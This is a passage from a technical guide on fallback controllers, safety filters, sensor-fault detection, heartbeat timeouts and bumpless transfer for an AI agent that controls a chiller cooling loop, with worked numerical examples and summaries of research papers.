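J ≤ (1 + λ) × J† + h × b.

J is the agent's total penalty after h decisions, and J† is the total the fallback would have reached under the same conditions. The operator chooses λ and b, which set how much worse than the fallback the agent may be. For the cooling loop, the penalty for each decision could be how many degrees the water is above 9 °C. If the fallback would have reached a total of 10 after 100 decisions, and λ is 0.1 and b is 0.02, the agent's total may be at most 1.1 × 10 + 100 × 0.02 = 13.

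The bound holds at every decision in every run, including the first ones, when the agent has learned almost nothing. But it is relative to the fallback, so if the fallback regularly overheats the water, the agent may overheat it slightly more. The bound also applies to a running total, so an agent that had used only 5 of its 13 would have 8 left, and the bound by itself would let it use all 8 at once on water at 17 °C. Yang and colleagues distinguish their guarantee from one that keeps a system out of forbidden states.

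The agent doesn't observe what would have happened under the fallback, so the method can't compare the two totals directly. Instead it limits how far each action may depart from the fallback's action in the current state, and it treats these departures as a budget. For this to work, the designers must know how strongly a change in state or action can affect the costs and the plant. The fallback's own actions must change gradually as the state changes. If the fallback started from two slightly different states, the gap between the results must also stay within a known multiple of the initial gap.

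Yang and colleagues use rule-based data-centre cooling as a motivating example, but such rules may well break these last two assumptions. If a rule starts a second chiller at 8.0 °C, the plant behaves quite differently at 7.99 and 8.01 °C. Someone applying the method to a real cooling system would first have to smooth the old rules or show that the jumps don't matter. The experiments were on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions, not on cooling.

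#### Staying within limits

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) gives the guarantee closest to what a plant needs. It assumes a safety controller that lists, for every state in some region, at least one action that keeps the system in that region. As with Simplex, a filtered system that starts in that region never breaks a limit.

Most filters step in only at the last moment and use a fixed fallback or pick a safe action at random, which can leave the system stuck short of its goal. Jin and colleagues instead choose among the safe actions by looking several steps ahead. If the agent's plan would become unsafe within those steps, their program simulates possible futures, including the filter's own corrections, and picks the action that looks best. The filter still checks this action, so a poor prediction reduces performance without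 affecting safety.

The paper tests the method on small grid worlds, where a program can list every state. It does not cover how to build the safety controller, and the other two papers do not cover how to build their fallbacks. For a plant, building the fallback is most of the work. An engineer who relies on a theorem about an inherited guarantee still has to show that the incumbent controller meets the theorem's conditions.

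### Choosing and documenting a fallback

A plant with 12 setpoints and several ways for the agent to fail requires many small decisions, and working through them in a fixed order makes it harder to miss one.

1. **List the values.** Write down everything the agent sends, with its units, and the hazard on each side of it. For chilled water, these would include overheating above and freezing or condensation below.
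2. **Work out how long holding is safe.** Start from the worst state and the worst last command that the filter allows, at the highest credible load.
3. **Subtract the delays.** In the example, 15 minutes minus ten for the equipment leaves five, so the plant must act at the first missed command.
4. **Decide whether the process can stop.** If it can, write down the order in which equipment has to stop. If it can't, the last automatic fallback must be a controller that responds to measurements.
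5. **Choose the simplest fallback that lasts until the next one is ready.** Simple ones have fewer ways to fail. Another language model would be a poor choice, since CISA advises that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.
6. **Check the values together.** Stored values have to satisfy the same joint limits as the agent's commands.
7. **Set the conditions for moving on.** CISA recommends defined thresholds for returning to systems without AI. The same approach works for moving from one fallback to the next.
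8. **Record the reasons and an owner.** The entry should state the assumptions, such as the maximum load, and the events that require a new check. Cleaning a heat exchanger, recalibrating a thermometer and replacing a pump all qualify.

CISA also wants the plant's safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Keeping each entry to a few lines helps an operator find the right one during an incident. The entries for the example loop's cooling setpoint might be as follows.

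| Failure | First response | Assumes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command at a check | order 1,200 kW immediately | load of 1,000 kW or less until the cooling arrives | incumbent takes over when the water is back at 8 °C |
| Filter finds a command unsafe | send the closest safe command | the filter's model is right | incumbent takes over if rejections continue; engineers examine the agent |
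| Limits rule out every command | order 1,200 kW | the chillers can deliver it | incumbent takes over at 8 °C; the authors of the limits resolve the conflict |
| Load above 1,150 kW | order 1,200 kW and reduce the machines' load to 1,000 kW | the machines respond before the water reaches its limit | safety system shuts down the machines |

The "assumes" column is the most likely to prevent an accident, because an engineer who adds 200 kW of new machines two years later can see from it that the first entry no longer holds.

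## What changes when measurements or communications are unreliable

The filter on the example loop accepts a cut to 800 kW only when the water is at or below 9.0 °C, and one of the loop's fallbacks runs the chillers at 1,200 kW until the water returns to 8 °C. Both rules depend on a thermometer, and if it is wrong, the water can overheat even though every program works as designed. Late or lost messages cause similar problems, because the agent may decide on old information or the plant may never receive the decision.

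### Kinds of bad reading and the tests for them

| Fault | Example on the loop | Test most likely to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | no temperature arrives | a check for empty values |
| Stale | the latest value is 20 minutes old | timestamp |
| Stuck | 8.0 °C for an hour while cooling is at 800 kW | comparison with a model |
| Drifting | the error grows by 0.1 °C a month | a second thermometer or a heat balance |
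| Implausible | −40 °C, or a jump from 8 to 15 °C in five minutes | range and rate checks |
| Falsified | an attacker sends 8.0 °C while the water is at 9.9 °C | sensors the attacker can't reach |

A timestamp reveals a stale reading only if it records when the sensor took the measurement. If a gateway stamps each message with the forwarding time instead, an hour-old value will look new.

The limit for a rate check is the fastest that the loop's temperature can physically change. That happens under full cooling with no heat load, when the temperature falls by 24 °C an hour, or 2 °C in five minutes. If two consecutive readings show a faster change, at least one of them must be wrong, but the check doesn't catch smaller errors.

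Comparing a sensor's readings with a model's predictions is a better test for a stuck sensor than looking for repeated identical values, which a working sensor also gives when the temperature is constant. At 800 kW of cooling, the loop's water should warm by 1 °C in 15 minutes, so a thermometer that shows no change is probably stuck. At 1,000 kW, the water's true temperature doesn't change, so the comparison can't distinguish a stuck thermometer from a working one until the cooling or the load changes.

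A rate check misses sensor drift because drift is too slow. If a second thermometer disagrees with the first, the plant can tell that something is wrong but not which thermometer is at fault. With three, it can use the middle value, so readings of 9.0, 9.8 and 9.9 °C give 9.8 °C. This fails if two of them share an error, for example because a technician calibrated both against the same faulty reference.

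A heat balance can do the job of an extra sensor:

heat removed (kW) = flow (kg/s) × 4.19 × (return temperature − supply temperature).

Suppose 40 kg of water flows through the loop each second and returns from the machines 6.0 °C warmer. The water is carrying away about 1,000 kW of heat, which should match the machines' electricity meter, since nearly all the power they use becomes heat. If the supply thermometer reads 0.9 °C low, the calculation gives about 1,150 kW, and the mismatch is easy to notice. An error of 0.3 °C adds only 50 kW, which a slightly inaccurate flow meter could hide.

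Plants can often do a check like this with sensors they already have. When a single chiller is running, its own outlet thermometer and the one on the common supply pipe should show nearly the same temperature. Luo and colleagues plotted one against the other and found offsets, one of which changed abruptly when someone recalibrated the chillers' thermometers. The comparison is harder with several chillers running, because their water mixes in the common pipe.

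Falsified readings are the hardest to detect because an attacker can keep them within every range and make them agree with a model. What the filter can safely assume depends on how many sensors the attacker might control. Suppose three thermometers show 8.5, 8.6 and 9.6 °C. If at most one is false, the water is at about 8.5 °C and the filter can allow 800 kW. If two might be false, 9.6 °C could be the only genuine reading, and the filter should require at least 920 kW.

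Finding the false sensors can take a lot of computation. For example, five false sensors among 20 could be any of 15,504 combinations. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this search with a controller that works directly from past commands and measurements. The controller applies conservative bounds to a barrier-function condition, without first reconstructing the plant's full state. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions that guarantee safety for systems that act at intervals. Both papers cover only linear systems, which excludes a chiller plant that switches machines on and off.

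### Filling gaps in the data

If a sensor sent nothing in the current five-minute window, BCOOLER looked back over a configurable period and used an earlier measurement. During preparation, Luo and colleagues recalculated faulty values or inferred them from other variables where they could, and dropped the rest from the training data. They also made a checklist of the faults from the first building, which made work on the second building much quicker.

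On the example loop, the look-back period should be short because, at 800 kW, the temperature can rise another third of a degree for every five minutes since the measurement. The program should also pass on the original measurement time with the value, or the filter will treat an old temperature as current.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts the temperature of each air-conditioning unit in a hotel five minutes ahead. When a sensor reading is missing, the system substitutes a typical value for that sensor and time of day. It stores one such value for every five-minute slot of the day and averages it with each new reading for that slot. If the stored value for 3 pm is 23.0 °C and today's reading is 24.0 °C, the new stored value is 23.5 °C. The system never updates stored values with filled-in data.

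Replacing a missing reading with a typical past value is sensible for a forecast but risky for a safety limit, because the limit matters most when conditions are unusual. If the AI agent has just cut cooling, for example, yesterday's temperature at 3 pm is poor evidence of today's.

The forecaster also learns from every new reading, so a bad reading can distort its later forecasts. Ali and colleagues check for missing and out-of-range values and limit how much each model parameter can change in one cycle. In a replay of the hotel's data, three single-reading spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C left no lasting offset, and the forecasts settled within one to nine cycles. A bad reading within the permitted range still shifts the model once. A drifting sensor would be worse because it adds a small error in every cycle. The model could gradually learn to treat the drift as normal, and comparing readings with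 its forecasts would then no longer reveal the fault.

### How one reading can defeat every layer

Suppose the loop's water is at 8.0 °C and the agent cuts cooling to 800 kW. At that moment the thermometer sticks.

1. Five minutes later the water is at 8.33 °C. The agent receives a reading of 8.0 °C and requests 800 kW again.
2. The filter uses the same reading, which is below 9.0 °C, and passes the request.
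3. This repeats at every decision, and the water reaches 10 °C after half an hour.
4. If an operator switches to the incumbent controller, it also receives 8.0 °C, which is within its normal band, and leaves the cooling at 800 kW.

The agent, the filter, the incumbent and the network all work correctly here, but the thermometer is faulty. A safety system with its own thermometer would stop the machines at 9.8 °C, after 27 minutes, but nothing would stop them if it shared the faulty one.

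Comparing the measured temperature with the temperature expected from the commands would reveal the fault much earlier. After ten minutes at 800 kW, the water should be at 8.67 °C. If the alarm threshold is a difference of 0.5 °C, the plant can order full cooling at that point. The extra output arrives ten minutes later, and the water peaks at 9.33 °C.

Phaidra's *Virtual Plant Operator Technology* (2024), a vendor's description of its AI control system, lists sensor drift among the faults that trigger a return to local control. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. When a sensor has failed, reverting helps only if the local controls use a different sensor or the operators know which reading to distrust.

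### BCOOLER's miscalibrated chillers

An agent can also learn to depend on a sensor's error. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the main supply pipe at its 45 °F limit only because the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the pipe's. Luo and colleagues present this as one of the agent's improvements over the incumbent controller.

BCOOLER had learned only the difference between the two thermometers. If the main thermometer had been reading 2 °F low and the chiller's had been right, BCOOLER would have learned the same setpoint, and the water would have been at 47 °F while the limit check showed 45 °F.

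If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer and the agent kept requesting 47 °F, the main pipe would go 2 °F over its limit, just as it would with a stored value of 47 °F. This is inferred from the figures; Luo and colleagues do not describe such an event. BCOOLER's ten networks all learned from the old data, so the margin for disagreement among them would offer little protection. The team retrained them daily, but one day adds only about 290 examples, compared with roughly 10,000 in a month of data. The live supply temperature might correct the predictions sooner. If it didn't, the automatic check for violations would have to remove the agent from control.

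A plant can avoid this by treating recalibration as a change to the equipment. Operators would first return control to the incumbent controller, then correct the old data for the offset and test the agent's predictions before putting the agent back in control.

In a field trial in homes, reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the agent measured the temperature of the air returning to the heating and cooling system, while the thermostat that carried out its setpoints used its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often reached its target early and stopped the equipment, so energy use was lower than the agent had predicted and the agent learned from biased data. The researchers knowingly accepted this mismatch to get the better sensor's data.

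### Tightening limits for error and age

If a sensor's error has a known bound, the filter can allow for it. On the example loop, the highest reading at which the filter can accept 800 kW is

10 − 4 × (age of reading + 5 + 10) ÷ 60 − error,

with times in minutes and temperatures in degrees Celsius. The 5 is the wait until the next decision, the 10 is the delay before extra cooling arrives, and 4 °C an hour is the warming rate.

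| Thermometer | Highest reading for 800 kW |
|---|---|
| exact and current | 9.0 °C |
| accurate to ±0.3 °C | 8.7 °C |
| exact, 10 minutes old | 8.3 °C |
| accurate to ±0.3 °C, 10 minutes old | 8.0 °C |

The last row lowers the threshold by 0.3 °C for measurement error and by 0.67 °C for the age of the reading, so a newer reading would help this plant more than a more accurate thermometer.

The allowance for age assumes that the water may have been warming at the full 4 °C an hour. If the filter has a record showing that 1,000 kW was running throughout those ten minutes, and the load was constant, the water hasn't warmed and the threshold returns to 8.7 °C.

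A safety limit needs an allowance only for measurement errors that make the system look safer than it is. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes this point about barrier functions, where overestimating the safety margin may be dangerous but underestimating it is merely conservative. A thermometer that might read up to 0.1 °C low or 0.5 °C high needs an allowance of only 0.1 °C against overheating, but 0.5 °C against freezing.

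BCOOLER's margin for disagreement among its ten networks doesn't cover sensor error, because all ten receive the same reading. An engineer has to add a separate allowance for sensor error.

### How long to wait for a heartbeat

A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence shows that the agent or its connection has failed. The timeout is how long the plant waits without one before it starts the fallback. Its longest safe value is

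timeout = margin ÷ warming rate − fallback delay.

For a crash just after a cut to 800 kW at 9.0 °C, this gives the familiar 15 − 10 = 5 minutes.

Small changes in the margin change the timeout a lot. With a safety trip at 9.8 °C, the margin lasts 12 minutes and the timeout falls to two minutes. If the thermometer reads 0.3 °C low and nobody has tightened the filter's threshold, the true margin lasts 10.5 minutes and the timeout is 30 seconds. From a true temperature of 9.4 °C, the formula gives minus one minute, so no timeout is short enough and the filter should have refused the cut.

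The timeout also has to allow for the time between the plant's checks of the timer. If the plant checks once a minute, it can detect an expired timer up to a minute late, so the timeout on the example loop should be four minutes instead of five.

Very short timeouts make the plant switch to its fallback needlessly. Suppose the agent sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 1 percent of them at random. The plant will switch about 14 times a day if it reacts to a single missing heartbeat, but only about once in two years if it waits for three in a row. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the actual rate would be higher, but waiting for three is still well worth it on this loop. The heartbeat should also be more frequent than the agent's decisions, because with only one message every five minutes, the plant would have to act on the first loss.

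A heartbeat can keep arriving after the agent has frozen if a separate program sends it. The heartbeat should therefore come from the agent's main program and include the age of the newest plant data the agent has received. Phaidra describes a heartbeat for the connection and separate tests for stale data and high latency, but gives no timeout values.

Connections can also fail in one direction. The agent may keep receiving temperatures while its commands get lost, so it plans as if 1,000 kW were running when the plant is still at 800 kW. To prevent this, the agent should read back the setpoint the plant is using. Commands also need an expiry time. A request for 800 kW made when the water was at 8.5 °C may arrive 15 minutes late, when the water has reached 9.5 °C. The plant should discard the late request, or at least check it against a current reading.

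### Filters that work from estimated states

A filter often needs quantities that no sensor measures, or better values than one noisy sensor provides. An estimator supplies them by predicting the new state from the last estimate and the command, then moving the prediction part of the way towards the measurement. If the loop was at 9.4 °C and ran at 880 kW for five minutes, the prediction is 9.6 °C. If the thermometer shows 9.8 °C and the estimator moves 30 percent of the way, the estimate is 9.66 °C.

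For safety, the filter also needs a bound on how wrong the estimate can be. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, update such a bound at every step. In simplified form,

new bound = ρ × old bound + d,

where ρ is a number below 1 that describes how fast old errors fade, and d is the most that new disturbances and noise can add. With invented values of ρ = 0.7 and d = 0.09 °C, a bound of 0.6 °C shrinks to 0.51, then 0.45, and settles at 0.3 °C. If the readings stop, old errors on the cooling loop no longer fade. Unmeasured changes in heat load might then add 0.05 °C per step, and after four missed readings the bound would be 0.5 °C.

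Their filter plans several steps ahead, as other predictive filters do, but every plan must be safe for all the states the bound allows. If it can't find a new plan at some step, it follows what remains of the last good one and then switches to a known safe policy. Brunke and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits whatever the agent requests, provided that:

- a safe plan exists at the start;
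- the first error bound is correct;
- disturbances and noise stay within their stated bounds;
- the model meets certain stability conditions;
- a known policy can keep the system safe from the end of each plan.

In a simulation of a weight on a spring, the filter could measure the weight's position but not its speed. The test commands broke the limits immediately without the filter, but the weight stayed within them for all 60 steps when the filter was used.

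van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, start from a backup controller instead. Their filter predicts where the backup would take the system, draws an envelope around that path to cover the estimation error, and requires the whole envelope to be safe. The envelope has to allow for the backup's own mistakes, since the backup will also act on the estimate. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that a safe command always exists, even when the equipment has limited power. They assume bounded sensor noise and a model with no unknown disturbances. The second assumption suits a cooling plant poorly, because its heat load changes in ways that no model fully predicts.

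Predicting the risk of each action directly from a window of recent measurements and commands, as Liu and colleagues do, takes less computation than estimating the full state. In their simulated patients, this took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for a method that tracks the probability of every hidden state. On the example loop, the window would have to cover at least ten minutes of commands, or it would omit cooling commands that haven't yet taken effect. Unlike Brunke and colleagues' method, this one has no proof that the plant will stay within its limits.

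These proofs cover a stuck thermometer only if its error stays within the assumed bound. A filter that allows for ±0.3 °C of error can be wrong by any amount once the sensor fails, so the plant still needs the tests for bad readings.

### Conditions outside the training data

Sometimes every reading is correct but the situation was missing from the controller's training data. In the hotel that Ali and colleagues studied, the historical data showed the small room units' fans as always on, because the export lacked the fan status. In live data, the fans were off in 23 percent of cycles. The controller had also never trained on units that measure only room temperature, and its commands for them swung between extremes. These did no damage because the controller was in shadow mode, computing commands from live data without controlling the plant.

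A monitor can check for such conditions by giving each situation an anomaly score and triggering the fallback when the score is high. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) points out that a monitor that always triggers would be safe but useless. The paper sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recorded examples. In the basic version, an engineer who wants to miss at most 5 percent of faults might collect 99 faults, rank their anomaly scores, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new fault of the same kind then has a 5 percent chance of scoring below the threshold.

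The basic method covers a single test, but a plant runs the monitor at every decision, so the paper adapts the method for repeated use. The recorded examples must also resemble the data the monitor will receive in operation, which depends partly on which controller was running when engineers collected them. If an agent retrains every day, the calibration may slowly become out of date.

When unfamiliar conditions are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it rarely misjudges normal conditions. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor detects 95 percent of those but also triggers on 1 percent of normal checks. In 1,000 checks, it will raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones. If it checks every five minutes, operators will get about three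 false alarms a day and may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would prevent many false alarms, but on the example loop it would use up the whole five minutes available. A milder response to a single alarm is to tighten the filter, for instance by refusing any request below 1,000 kW until the score falls. Each false alarm then slightly reduces the plant's energy savings, and the plant reserves the full fallback for stronger evidence.

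### Which fallbacks still work

The right fallback depends on what has been lost.

| Lost | Still usable | No longer usable |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's thermometer | a timed sequence of cooling outputs; a setpoint table indexed by heat load | incumbent rules that need the temperature; "1,200 kW until the water reaches 8 °C" |
| The heat-load meter | the incumbent, if it uses only temperature; 1,200 kW until the water reaches 8 °C | the setpoint table, except its row for the highest load |
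| All remote data | stored setpoints; the incumbent with on-site sensors | a cloud-based agent; rules that need an online weather feed |
| The local controller | manual controls on the chillers; shutting down the machines; a separate safety system | every setpoint, whether stored or new |

Without a thermometer, full cooling has to end after a set time. Suppose the last good reading was 9.0 °C, with 1,000 kW of cooling running. The plant can supply 1,200 kW for half an hour, which lowers the water to 7.0 °C, and then match the cooling to the load shown on the meter. If the cooling is then 1 percent too low, the water warms by 0.2 °C an hour and takes 15 hours to reach the limit. That gives a technician enough time to fit a new thermometer, or staff enough time to take readings by hand.

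When remote data disappears, any limit that depends on it should switch to its strictest value. For example, if the permitted water temperature varies between 45 and 50 °F with the weather, the plant should use 45 °F until the weather data returns.

Losing the local controller leaves the least time to respond. If the chillers stop with it, the water warms by 20 °C an hour and goes from 9.0 °C to the limit in three minutes. A stored setpoint can't help because nothing is left to apply it. A separate device has to monitor the local controller's heartbeat and shut down the machines automatically, since an operator probably couldn't reach the chillers in time.

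## Switching to the fallback and giving control back

A fallback protects the plant only once it controls the equipment. Suppose the example loop is at 8.5 °C when the agent cuts cooling to 800 kW and crashes. The transfer should then run in this order:

1. Trigger. At the next check, five minutes after the cut, the local controller finds no new command. It stores the reason for the transfer, which will later determine how the agent may return. The water is at 8.83 °C.
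2. Removal of write access. The local controller stops accepting the agent's commands. If the agent was only slow, its next request for 800 kW could otherwise overwrite the fallback.
3. Start of the fallback. The local controller orders 1,200 kW and deletes the agent's stored value.
4. Confirmation. It reads the setpoint back from the chillers within seconds, then checks that the extra cooling arrives ten minutes later, when the water is at 9.5 °C.
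5. Alarm. The operator gets one message with the cause, the controller now in charge and the setpoint in force. This goes out straight after the setpoint check, without waiting for the cooling.
6. Record. The log keeps the measurements, the agent's last proposals and the time of each step.

If cooling is still at 800 kW when the water reaches 9.5 °C, the water will reach the limit in seven and a half minutes. A second command to the chillers would take ten minutes to work, so the machines have to give off less heat. The local controller should therefore also check for earlier signs of trouble, such as a chiller that hasn't started within a minute of the command.

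Equipment can't always confirm that it carried out a command. National Instruments' *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, a reference on a digital network for plant devices, lists an error for outputs that don't match their commands. But the company's FP-3000 device doesn't support reading outputs back.

Hobbs and colleagues list requirements for the F-16's ground-avoidance filter, including telling the pilot when a recovery begins and ends and recording data on every activation. A plant's record should also show which controller was in charge at each moment. Otherwise, an agent like BCOOLER, which learned some relationships only from its own exploration, would train on the wrong data.

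### When the agent's last command stays in force

Removing the agent's write access leaves its last setpoint in place. On the network that NI describes, a control block in "remote cascade" mode copies its setpoint from an outside program. If that program stops refreshing the value for a set time, the block leaves the mode, which NI calls mode shedding. In a manufacturer's manual reposted on ManualsOnline, the block drops to automatic mode and uses a local setpoint. That setpoint may well be the agent's last value, because the block copied it there.

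Offshore's *Fieldbus enables operators to attain control in the field* presents it as an advantage that a field loop can keep running at its last setpoint when communication fails. Engineers can also configure the loop to go to a predetermined state. In the example loop, staying at 800 kW takes the water from 8.5 °C to the limit in 22.5 minutes, while the display correctly shows that the agent is no longer in control.

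Command priorities can cause the same problem. If a command from the agent remains active and has a higher priority than the incumbent's, the incumbent may calculate sensible values that never reach the equipment. The transfer therefore has to clear or override the agent's command, and the readback has to check the value the chillers are using, not just the one the incumbent sent.

When an agent sets several values, the fallback has to change them together. If it switches from three pumps to two but leaves the old flow setpoint in place, that setpoint may be higher than two pumps can deliver.

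### Bumpless transfer

Many incumbent controllers are proportional-integral (PI) controllers, which calculate their output from the gap between a measurement and its target. For cooling, the formula is

u = Kp × e + I, with I = Ki × ∫ e dt.

Here u is the cooling output and e is the error, the water temperature minus its target. The proportional term, Kp × e, depends on the current error, and the integral term, I, adds up past errors.

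The integral term is necessary because a proportional term alone leaves a permanent error when the load changes. Suppose the target is 8 °C, Kp is 100 kW per degree, and the controller adds a fixed 1,000 kW in place of the integral. If the load rises to 1,100 kW, the water settles at 9 °C, because it takes a one-degree error to produce the extra 100 kW. With an integral term, the output keeps rising until the water is back at 8 °C.

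The integral is also what makes the output jump at a transfer. Suppose an operator takes the agent out of control for maintenance while the water is at 8.2 °C and cooling is at 1,000 kW. If the incumbent's integral is still 1,100 kW from a hot afternoon last week, its output is 100 × 0.2 + 1,100 = 1,120 kW, a jump of 120 kW. For a bumpless transfer, the program first sets

I = current output − Kp × e = 1,000 − 20 = 980 kW.

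The incumbent's first command is then 1,000 kW. With Ki at 100 kW per degree per hour, the integral term grows by only about 1.7 kW over the next five minutes.

A worse jump can follow if the incumbent keeps adding up errors while the agent is in control. If the agent holds the water at 9 °C for eight hours, the incumbent's integral grows by 800 kW, even though its output isn't being used. When it takes over, its output is the maximum of 1,200 kW, and it doesn't begin to reduce cooling until the water is below 4 °C. Engineers call this windup. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, simulated a heating controller left running overnight while the heating was off. The room then overshot its target by more than 6 °C, but by less than half a degree when they switched the controller off overnight.

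Another remedy, back-calculation, worked equally well in that simulation. It continually pulls the integral towards the value that matches the real output:

rate of change of I = Ki × e + (actual output − calculated output) ÷ Tt.

Tt sets how quickly the integral follows. During agent control, the actual output is the agent's command, so the incumbent is always nearly ready to take over. Its output doesn't exactly match the agent's command while an error persists. If the water stays one degree above target and Tt is six minutes, the transfer would cause a jump of 10 kW, which is harmless on this loop.

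*A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC* (2021) describes both approaches for another type of controller, and uses tracking when the controller's internal values have time to settle before it takes over. After a sudden crash, calculating the starting value directly is safer if the incumbent controller has not been tracking.

Some controllers avoid a jump in output at the switch by calculating only the change in output at each step and adding it to the present command, whichever controller set that command. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) reports a test in which two such controllers shared one stored output. Control passed between them without a jump, even while the system was still responding to a change.

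Controllers that use several past measurements need more preparation. *Adaptive Control* (2024) sets the target equal to the current measurement, stores the current command in the controller's memory, and repeats this until the memory is full. Something must then move the target back, or the controller will hold the water at the temperature it had at the transfer. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) starts the incoming controller from the internal state that best matches the last real input and output.

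### When to ramp and when to jump

A bumpless transfer starts the fallback from the old controller's command, so it can be dangerous when that command caused the problem. The table compares four ways to start the fallback at the first check after the agent cuts cooling to 800 kW and crashes.

| Start of the fallback | Peak after a cut at 9.0 °C | Peak after a cut at 8.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| jump to 1,200 kW | 10.0 °C | 9.5 °C |
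| PI controller with its integral at 1,000 kW | 10.0 °C | 9.5 °C |
| ramp of 100 kW every five minutes | 10.2 °C | 9.7 °C |
| bumpless transfer to the same PI controller | 10.8 °C | 10.4 °C |

The bumpless transfer breaks the limit in both cases because it starts at 800 kW and the integral builds up slowly. With its integral at the normal 1,000 kW, the same controller immediately commands over 1,080 kW, and the plant needs this jump. The ramp is acceptable after a cut at 8.5 °C but not after one at 9.0 °C, so an engineer has to check it against the worst state the filter allows.

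Ramps are safer when the jump itself could do harm and there is time for a gradual change. For example, a sudden drop in water flow can trip a running chiller. Once the loop is back at 8 °C, lowering the cooling over ten minutes from 1,200 kW to match the load wastes only a little cooling. As with the agent's rate limit, only reductions in cooling should be gradual.

The values along a ramp also have to be permitted. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the agent's action with a safe one:

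action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × safe action.

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. If the agent's action is 800 kW, the safe action is 1,200 kW and λ is 0.5, the plant would receive 1,000 kW. Cao and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real cart balancing a pole.

A blend of two permitted actions is certain to be permitted only if the permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Simple ranges are convex, but the permitted speeds of a fan that vibrates badly between 30 and 40 percent are not. A slow ramp from 25 to 45 percent would keep the fan in the range where it vibrates most, so a quick change is better. The number of running chillers can't be ramped gradually either, because it must be a whole number.

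### Repeated switching

The earlier agent that always requested 800 kW regained control whenever the water cooled to 9.0 °C, so control switched between the agent and the fallback in a half-hour cycle.

One remedy is to use separate thresholds for taking control from the agent and giving it back. If the agent can regain control only at 8.0 °C, each cycle takes an hour instead of half an hour. That halves the number of transfers but doubles the temperature swing, from one degree to two. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in thermostats, where a narrower gap between the on and off temperatures keeps the temperature steadier but causes more wear.

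They also describe a ventilation damper that opened fully when carbon dioxide rose above 900 parts per million. The level had to fall 100 parts per million below a threshold before the damper moved back. This prevented rapid switching, but the level briefly reached 1,046, above the 1,000 limit. Separate thresholds for switching and switching back control how often the plant switches, but the filter still has to keep the plant within limits.

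A minimum dwell time keeps the fallback in control for a fixed period after each transfer. With a two-hour minimum, the same agent would cause about ten cycles a day instead of 48. Two hours at 1,200 kW would bring the water close to freezing, so the incumbent has to take over partway through. The minimum should apply only to the agent's return, because keeping the agent in control for two hours could block an urgent transfer to the fallback.

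Equipment timers need to carry over between controllers. If a chiller may switch at most once every two hours but each transfer of control resets the timer, repeated transfers could start and stop the chiller every few minutes.

None of these measures corrects the agent, which keeps requesting 800 kW. A latch can stop the cycle by keeping the fallback in control. Hobbs and colleagues give three example conditions for releasing it: a fixed time, a particular plant state, or a decision by a person. The F-16's filter uses the aircraft's state, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. If a plant agent keeps failing in the same way, only a person can judge whether the cause is fixed.

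### BCOOLER's rules and automatic return

At the BCOOLER sites, the existing controller ran the plant by default. When the agent was ready, it began sending recommendations, but these had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. AI control ended automatically if a violation exceeded the tolerance or an action was missing. The agent's developers or Trane could also turn off AI control if they were uncomfortable with the agent's recommendations.

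After a manual removal, Trane had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume. Luo and colleagues don't say whether this also applied after an automatic exit, but it probably did, since the incumbent was the default and flipping the switch started AI control.

Requiring a manual return to AI control makes someone look at what caused the fallback. The BCOOLER team found some of its data faults only because the plant had removed the agent from control. If control had returned automatically after a few minutes, the team might have taken longer to notice them.

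Requiring an operator to restore the agent reduces its operating time. If the network fails for a minute three times a day and an operator takes two hours to restore the agent each time, the agent is not in control for six hours a day, a quarter of the day. With automatic return after 15 minutes, it would lose 45 minutes a day. Operators who have to reset the agent often also learn to flip the switch without investigating, which removes the main benefit of having a person do it.

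The better choice depends on why the agent lost control. These rules would suit the example loop.

| Reason for the transfer | Return | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Brief loss of connection | automatic | 15 minutes of steady heartbeats and current data, with the water at or below 8 °C |
| Third loss of connection in a day | by a person | someone has found the network fault |
| Limit exceeded, or repeated refusals by the filter | by a person | an engineer can explain the agent's actions |
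| No permitted action | by a person | the authors of the limits have resolved the conflict |
| Faulty sensor | by a person | a technician has repaired it and engineers have checked the agent's predictions |

Plant devices can already support this choice. In NI's reference, an output block that enters its "fault state" can also change its target mode to manual. If that option is off, the target mode stays the same, so the block may return to remote control when communication recovers.

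Returning control to the agent is also a transfer, so the agent should receive the current data and setpoint before it regains write access, and its first command should be a small step from that setpoint. If the agent kept computing in shadow mode during the outage, the operator can compare its proposals with what the incumbent controller did.

### The operator as a fallback

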